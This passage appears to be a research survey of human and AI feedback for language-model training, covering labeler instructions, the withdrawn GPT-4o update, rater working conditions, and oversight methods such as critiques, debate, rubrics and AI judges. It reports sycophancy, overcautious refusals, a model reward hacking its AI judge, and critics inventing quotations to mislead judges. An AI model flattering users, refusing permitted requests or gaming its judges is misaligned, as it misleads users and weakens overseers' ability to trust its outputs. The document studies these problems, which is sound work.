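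This could have happened even if every labeler was right about pumpkins. A comparison records only which response the labeler preferred. Unless the data include enough pairs in which labelers preferred a direct answer to a hedged one, the reward model can't learn that hedging suits hard questions better than easy ones. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess, because the researchers did not count how often the model hedged or train a version without the instruction.

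The InstructGPT researchers don't trace every fault to the labelers. The model tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained few prompts with false premises.

The labelers' priorities probably had a larger effect. They put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the resulting model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even if that could cause harm. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful text, but much more toxic when a prompt asked for toxic text. Ratings that reward following the user's wishes above all else would likely produce both results.

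For the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the researchers wrote a more exact rule. Labelers could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless output only if it was much more helpful and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they could consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

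This rule settles which criterion comes first, but labelers still have to decide what counts as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful". They also have to notice a mistake before they can weigh it. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers split four to three between a fuller summary with a mistake and an accurate but narrower one, and they could have split the same way under this rule.

All 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a voluntary, anonymous survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Those who were confused may not have answered. One would also expect this result from underspecified instructions, because a labeler who fills a gap with their own interpretation may never notice it. Asking raters whether they understand the instructions is therefore a poor way to find out whether they all understand them the same way.

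OpenAI (2023) wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its models still sometimes behaved badly after RLHF, and that this can happen when "instructions to labelers were underspecified" during data collection for the reward model. The models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and sometimes refused innocent requests or hedged too much. When a user asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it declined, saying it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version said it couldn't endorse smoking, then suggested discount shops and airport duty-free.

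Ouyang and colleagues considered training InstructGPT to refuse some requests, but worried that it would refuse harmless ones too.

OpenAI did not publish the instructions behind the cigarette refusal, so how they led to it can only be inferred. Suppose a guide tells labelers to reject harmful content but doesn't mention legal products that damage health. Labelers who read "harmful" broadly will prefer the refusal. The reward model then learns to score refusals higher when a prompt mentions cigarettes, and may do the same for alcohol or kitchen knives. Similarly, a guide that tells labelers to favor helpful answers but doesn't mention crime could produce a model that helps with criminal requests.

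OpenAI's main remedy was an extra reward from GPT-4 itself, which classified responses using a written rubric. The finished model answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and its responses to sensitive requests, such as requests for medical advice, followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, the safety prompts and the example answers, so these figures don't show how much of the earlier trouble came from unclear instructions.

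Anthropic's researchers later concluded that their early assistants had learned to avoid controversial questions because crowdworkers, left to define harm for themselves, rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Raters asked which of two replies is less harmful are likely to choose one that avoids the subject, because it contains nothing to object to. A refusal that explained itself might have been better, but raters could choose only between the replies they were shown.

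In all these cases the developers diagnosed their own models and chose which faults to publish. They may also have found unclear instructions easier to accept as an explanation than some of the alternatives, since rewriting instructions is easier than giving raters knowledge they lack.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In the best-known case, the raters were ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their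 anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

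OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of a user also worsened the problem in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how such changes can favor flattery when combined. Suppose the existing reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the candid reply 0.6 ahead, so testing each separately reveals little. All three together put the flattering reply 0.2 ahead. If the starting model gave both replies equally often, the optimal policy with a penalty strength of 0.05 would give the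 flattering reply about 55 times as often as the candid one.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the explanation does not establish that those ratings caused the problem. OpenAI also considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because someone who has just read praise for their business plan can't yet know whether the plan will fail. The shoppers who rated an assistant before learning what they had bought were in a similar position. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has visible consequences, but users who never find out that the advice was bad will stay satisfied with it.

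OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good, including on behaviour | None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage |
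| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on users' approval, which had just been given more influence in training. A model could have done well in the trial by becoming either more useful or more flattering.

The expert testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Even so, they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the update's good results. It released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

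That is easier to say in hindsight. This was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about the others. OpenAI ignored a strong warning if its testers rarely had such doubts, but not if they had them about most updates.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises are not evidence that OpenAI made the changes.

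### What OpenAI's contractors see

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes leaked documents about hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The documents show that the contractors were training the model to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human.

A contractor first reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, then writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and finally rates and critiques a set of replies. The summary could be a useful check, because a reviewer can use it to see whether a strange rating came from a misread prompt. When one of InstructGPT's labelers misread a user's intent, the ranking alone would not have shown it.

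Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the user lives. Ouyang and colleagues had noted that their labelers could not see the context in which someone would use a response. A summary makes it easier to judge whether a reply suits the user, but it reduces the user's privacy. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information, and acknowledges that it can remove too little or too much. If it removes too much, the contractor may not see a fact that the reply depends on.

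One guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors still have to decide how much warmth is appropriate, which is close to the question that divided the psychiatrists. Since the GPT-4o episode, they also have to decide when warmth becomes flattery. Cox saw the instructions and the rating system, so the article is good evidence of what OpenAI asked for, but it can't show how well contractors applied the instructions or how much their ratings changed the model.

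### Rating answers outside one's field

Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip a comparison if they lacked the expertise to judge it, although labelers sometimes used a translation service to assess simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance first reported by TechCrunch, describes a similar rule for contractors who rated Google's Gemini. Until December 2024, they were told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics.

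The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a contractor without a scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to give the task to someone better.

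Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

This is a reasonable defence if Google keeps the different kinds of judgement separate. A person who knows no cardiology can tell whether an answer is well organised, but a clear layout could raise the score of an answer that gives the wrong dose. In the earlier example, where uninformed raters leaned towards a fluent wrong answer, the correct answer lost when only 10% of raters knew the subject. Most of the other 90% should have skipped the comparison under the old rule. The new rule keeps them in, so the outcome depends on whether anyone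 uses their notes to discount their judgements of accuracy, which Google's statement doesn't address.

The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect effects. If Google uses ratings to compare two versions of a model and releases the one that scores better, raters' mistakes affect what users receive, even if no ratings are used in training. The GPT-4o update shows how this can happen, since favourable user results helped persuade OpenAI to release it. But Google has not said how much such measurements count in its decisions, and the leaked rule doesn't show this either.

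### Training, deadlines and changing rules

Interviews that the Guardian published in September 2025 suggest that the problem persisted. Tangermann recounts them in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, on the website Futurism. Raters without special expertise had to check answers about subjects such as astrophysics, architecture and medicine. One described pressure to work faster while editing material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading it. Others described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. Google again replied that raters' feedback helps measure its systems and does not directly affect its models.

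These raters worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, and earned $16 to $21 an hour. A few interviews can establish that some raters had these problems but not how common the problems were, because people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and longer interviews with 15 of them. The Communications Workers of America union produced it with its affiliate for workers at Google's parent company and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Many worked to an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

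Other findings from the survey suggest why training falls short. About a quarter of respondents, and 56% of independent contractors, were not paid for time spent in training. Half of all respondents had been with their current employer for a year or less, which gives people little time to learn a set of guidelines before they change.

Nearly a third of the workers surveyed had been suspended, usually without pay. Communications Workers of America reports that companies often suspend people automatically for missing certain targets, and one worker complained that the platform never explained why. Such suspensions could distort ratings as well as being unfair. If a company checks its raters by how often they agree with one another, someone who spots an error that the others missed has a reason to keep quiet. The survey doesn't show how many companies set targets for agreement.

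The 160 respondents are not a random sample. The organisers found them through social media and workers' networks, and the union wants to improve their conditions. Respondents' jobs also ranged from content moderation to rating search results, so the 87% is not specific to people who compare chatbot responses. A few numbers are inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. Still, if inadequate training were rare, only a very unusual sample would produce 87%.

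InstructGPT's labelers were much more positive. They found the instructions clear, and 17 of the 19 who answered agreed that their pay was fair. Both surveys could be accurate. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk to the labelers often, which is hard to do with a very large workforce. Google, for example, may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers employed by seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate The Nation (2025) reported from someone who was working with GlobalLogic's raters.

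### The move to specialists

Companies have also been hiring people with more expertise. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. OpenAI used data from them in training, for example to make the model better at refusing to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

By 2025, supplying experts to AI companies had become a business. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI, which had started with large numbers of people doing simple labelling, was gradually bringing in better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. But OpenAI was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which had moved from recruiting technology staff to finding these experts.

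Some of these specialists worked on a project called Stagecraft. OpenAI and the company Handshake AI were paying 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour for it, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), a short item in an e-commerce newsletter. That is more than three times the $15 median in the union's survey. The freelancers came from hundreds of occupations, including soil science and commercial flying. Each invented a character with a job to do, specified what the finished work should contain, and wrote the prompts. Handshake reviewed every submission twice, and OpenAI reviewed it once more.

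A pilot who writes a task about planning a flight decides what a correct plan must contain before seeing any answer, so there is no fluent reply to persuade them, as there could be if they were choosing the better of two. The pilot could still leave out an assumption that changes the answer, as some of the experts who wrote exam questions did. Three reviews are more likely to catch this if at least one reviewer also knows how to fly.

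The reports show that companies are paying more for expertise, which suggests they think it is worth the cost. The reports don't show that the resulting models are better, or that specialists have replaced general raters. The contractors on Project Lily were reading a stream of ordinary conversations, for which there may be no relevant specialty.

### Raters who hand the work to a model

Raters who are paid for their own judgement may submit an AI's instead. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who all said that the rules forbade reviewers to use AI. Two said that companies had dismissed people for breaking such rules. One of these two said the dismissals were constant, and thought that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared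 to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

When raters copy a chatbot's verdicts, it matters because developers treat their labels as independent human judgements. Suppose three raters each choose the better response 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of comparisons, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all three instead copy the same chatbot, and it is also right 75% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time because the second and third labels add no information. The data still look better, because the raters now agree on every comparison.

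Developers sometimes use AI judges deliberately, as with the rule-based reward for GPT-4. They then know which labels came from a model and can check those labels separately, which they can't do when contractors use AI without telling them.

Contractors' secret use of chatbots is hard to detect. An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, frequent dashes and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is better and clicks on it leaves little trace except speed, and can hide that by waiting.

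The document also bars reviewers from explaining their suspicions, because contractors would then know what to hide. The precaution makes sense, but it means an honest contractor who writes repetitively cannot answer the accusation. Reviewers may not use Grammarly or AI translation either, so OpenAI's current rules are stricter than the practice on InstructGPT, where some labelers relied on translation software.

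Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and had stopped trying. This person sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response, but wasn't sure this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That is probably right if there are only a few such raters. If honest raters choose the better response 75% of the time, and 10% of the pool choose at random, the better response still wins 72.5% of comparisons. If that 10% always choose the worse response, the better one wins 67.5%, and its score lead under the Bradley–Terry formula falls to 0.73, from 1.10 with only honest raters. Training would still favour the better response, though less strongly. One saboteur can do more damage on a specialised subject, where a project may have only two or three people who can judge an answer and may collect only one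 label per comparison.

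## Trials of ways to improve raters' judgements

Better pay, longer deadlines and stable guidelines might solve some of the problems that raters describe, but researchers have mostly tested other remedies. They have hired specialists, built raters' beliefs or disagreements into the reward model, given raters help from AI, written more detailed criteria, delayed feedback until the outcome was known, and used a machine to judge instead of a person.

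### Critiques written by AI

Raters who work fast or outside their field can miss errors they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out. AI-written critiques are meant to help by listing possible faults in an output. Checking a suggested fault is usually easier than finding one, so critiques can be useful even if some of their suggestions are wrong.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help raters find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight model critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose, which raters found 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. In ordinary model-written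 summaries, raters found at least one flaw 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with critiques.

To check whether raters were accepting whatever the critic suggested, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged the flaws that raters reported. They considered 71% valid when raters had critiques and 73% when raters did not, so the extra flaws that raters reported with critiques were valid about as often as those they found without help.

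In RLHF, raters usually choose between two outputs, and the critiques helped much less with that task. Saunders and colleagues had first tested them on such comparisons, measuring raters' accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the gains from AI-written ones were small enough to be noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment. This measure may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who used a critique to catch an error that the five had missed would have been marked wrong.

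OpenAI later trained a critic for code, called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Training a critic by RLHF brings back the original problem, because a contractor who can't find a bug can't tell that a critique has missed it. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. When the contractors then ranked critiques of that code, they already knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

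CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to mention one that doesn't exist. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs and minor quibbles, though they still included more of these than people who worked alone.

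The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the critic had selected suspicious answers and its critiques may have persuaded some raters to give lower ratings. The result is still good evidence that the data contained errors that the first rater had missed.

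McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings because it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases. If every rater on a project uses the same critic, its blind spots lead them all to make the same errors.

AI critics may have a blind spot for missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A critic can quote a false sentence, but to notice an omission it has to know what the paper should contain. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't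 tell how many baseless complaints the best system also made.

### Arguments for both sides

When a single AI critic advises a rater, no one rebuts the critic's mistakes. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge may be able to check that point without being able to answer the whole question. The method works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

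*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debate lasted three rounds, and software marked whether each quotation came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

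| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single-adviser case, because the rater hears only from the model under training and the training favours whatever persuades the rater.

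Much of the benefit in this experiment may have come from the judges knowing which quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues' readers, by contrast, accepted invented evidence even with the passage on screen. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would be unable to tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. This is a weak test, because such an adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see all the relevant material, debate helped little or not at all.

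In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions when they heard from the critic as well as the proposer. The critic made no difference in the other two.

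In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's statement to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before paying for debates. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

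Human judges have had mixed results too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life". They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

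Of the two, only debate produced a significant improvement, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started lower, which left more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Discussion had brought the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study to about 95% agreement, but people can reach agreement through discussion without becoming more accurate.

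The same debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. In an earlier trial about COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with personas modelled on the human participants did better than the participants themselves, reaching 78.5% after debate compared with 70.1%.

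### Help that people follow too readily

In debates, the judge usually knows that one side is wrong. In practice, raters are more likely to have an assistant that is usually right, so they have good reason to defer to it, and its occasional mistakes are harder to catch.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the model or the people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people could have achieved this simply by answering the factual questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

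Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. They answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%). Reading both sides made them more reluctant to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. When a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of accuracy lost on the questions it gets right cancels three points gained on the questions it gets wrong. In a separate study, people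 who did their own research online became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an assistant's output cause this. They asked people to fact-check sentences that Gemini had written. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. For sentences where the assistant had low confidence, the researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

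Raters did best when the assistant showed them only search results and quotations. When the assistant's verdict, which they did not see, was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did about as well as without help. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. DeepMind researchers had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

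Showing raters two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided the harm but didn't help. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the outputs.

Even the best version had stopped helping by a later round, when practice had raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their judgements, and seeing the assistant's full output with its confidence made their judgements worse. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has begun to worsen their judgements.

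### Turning a vague instruction into criteria

None of this helps a rater who sees every fact but doesn't know what the developer wants. Such a rater needs a clearer standard. Developers increasingly provide one as a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each.

Suppose a user writes that their father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. Response A is short and correct. Response B covers more, but includes the false claim that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk of bleeding. The instruction "choose the more helpful and safe response" leaves raters to decide how much warning is enough. A developer could replace it with the criteria below.

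| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before he takes any | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests asking about a different painkiller | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells the user to go ahead without asking anyone | −6 | 0 | 0 |
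| Total | | 8 | 12 |

Raters who use this list should agree much more often, but they will agree in choosing the dangerous response. Whoever wrote the list didn't foresee the claim about food, so the response loses no points for it. A further criterion, "contains no false medical claims", would cover it, but raters would need medical knowledge to recognise a false claim, and the list was supposed to supply that knowledge. The criteria also leave out tone and whether the father has already taken a tablet. The points themselves depend on somebody's judgement that a warning is worth more than an alternative.

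OpenAI has used such lists for safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as that a refusal contains a brief apology and doesn't judge the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true of a response, and a weighted sum of its estimates became part of the reward. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The method would probably help less with factual mistakes, which are harder to spot than a missing apology.

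Written criteria have also been tested in medicine, which is a harder case. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a separate list for each conversation. An AI grader judges whether a response meets each criterion. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, which supports using it in their place. But physicians still disagreed about whether some responses met a criterion, so the written criteria left some room for interpretation.

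Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar lists for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model wrote the criteria for each medical or scientific question using a reference answer. Training on the resulting scores generally worked better than training on a single overall score from an AI judge. Having a model write the criteria saves experts' time, but a mistake in the reference answer can become a criterion.

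A rubric can also measure something different from what experts prefer. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined scores research reports partly by how many expected points they cover. Its overall scores matched experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs. Two experts agreed with each other on only 55%, so no score could have matched them all much better. Reported agreement for similar benchmarks is between 50% and 75%. The benchmark measures irrelevant paragraphs separately, because research systems included irrelevant material more often than they invented facts. If it only counted required points, a system could improve its score by including everything it found.

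Some developers publish general principles instead of, or as well as, detailed criteria. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it replaced with a new version in January 2026, explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. It also ranks priorities for when they conflict, with safety (not undermining human oversight) generally first, followed by ethics, Anthropic's more specific guidelines and helpfulness. Publishing the order lets outsiders see when a developer's priorities change, as they did for InstructGPT. But whoever applies the principles still has to decide whether a particular reply is, for example, honest or kind.

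### Feedback after the outcome

A clear criterion does little to help a rater who can't foresee what a response will lead to. In the shopping experiments, people rated an assistant highly until they learned what it had persuaded them to buy. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues address this by showing raters a plausible outcome before asking for feedback.

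An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. A shopper rates advice 5 if the product turns out to suit them and 1 if it doesn't. Product A suits 40% of such shoppers and product B suits 70%. One assistant recommends A and makes a false promise that leaves the shopper 90% sure it will suit them. The other recommends B and describes it accurately.

| Advice | Average rating before the outcome | Average rating after the outcome |
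|---|---|---|
| Product A, with a false promise | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Product B, described accurately | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Immediate feedback rewards the false promise, whereas feedback after the outcome rewards the accurate advice. The simulation doesn't have to be exact. If it predicts B correctly, accurate advice still gets the higher reward as long as the simulation shows A suiting fewer than 70% of shoppers. Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that hindsight reduces the incentive to mislead even when the AI system's own model of the world generates the outcomes. They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, and it improved on ordinary RLHF in all three.

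The outcomes of these choices arrive quickly and are easy to recognise. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of those years could rest on the same misconceptions as the advice. Good advice also sometimes ends badly through bad luck. This luck averages out over enough cases, but only if the simulated outcomes aren't biased towards one kind of advice.

### Handing the judgement to a machine

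Even when an AI assistant is more accurate than the people it helps, leaving some judgements to people can improve accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' trial, the AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, while a majority vote of unaided human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and letting people see the AI's quotations raised it to 91.3%.

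People therefore checked only about 15% of the sentences. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, because errors it makes with high confidence go into the data unchecked.

Measuring an AI judge on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well it will judge during training, when a model learns to produce answers the judge rates highly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

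During training, the judge's scores rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments that looked like the judge's own verdict. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic. The judge read each solution together with a critique and gave eight independent verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A third version used an answer checker instead of the judge.

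| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Fell as the model exploited the judge |
| AI judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. It also kept accuracy from falling, which was more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

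Critics also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, they won by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though solvers partly used their replies to write in capital letters and make accusations.

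The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in an ordinary preference comparison, than when the judge saw one at a time. These results come from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect in subjective tasks, where developers need judges most.

Persuasive prose doesn't affect a program that checks answers. Comparing a final number with an answer key takes no judgement, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Such checks save raters a great deal of work, but someone has to decide beforehand what to check.

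| What replaces the rater | Judgement it takes over | Judgement that someone still has to make |
|---|---|---|
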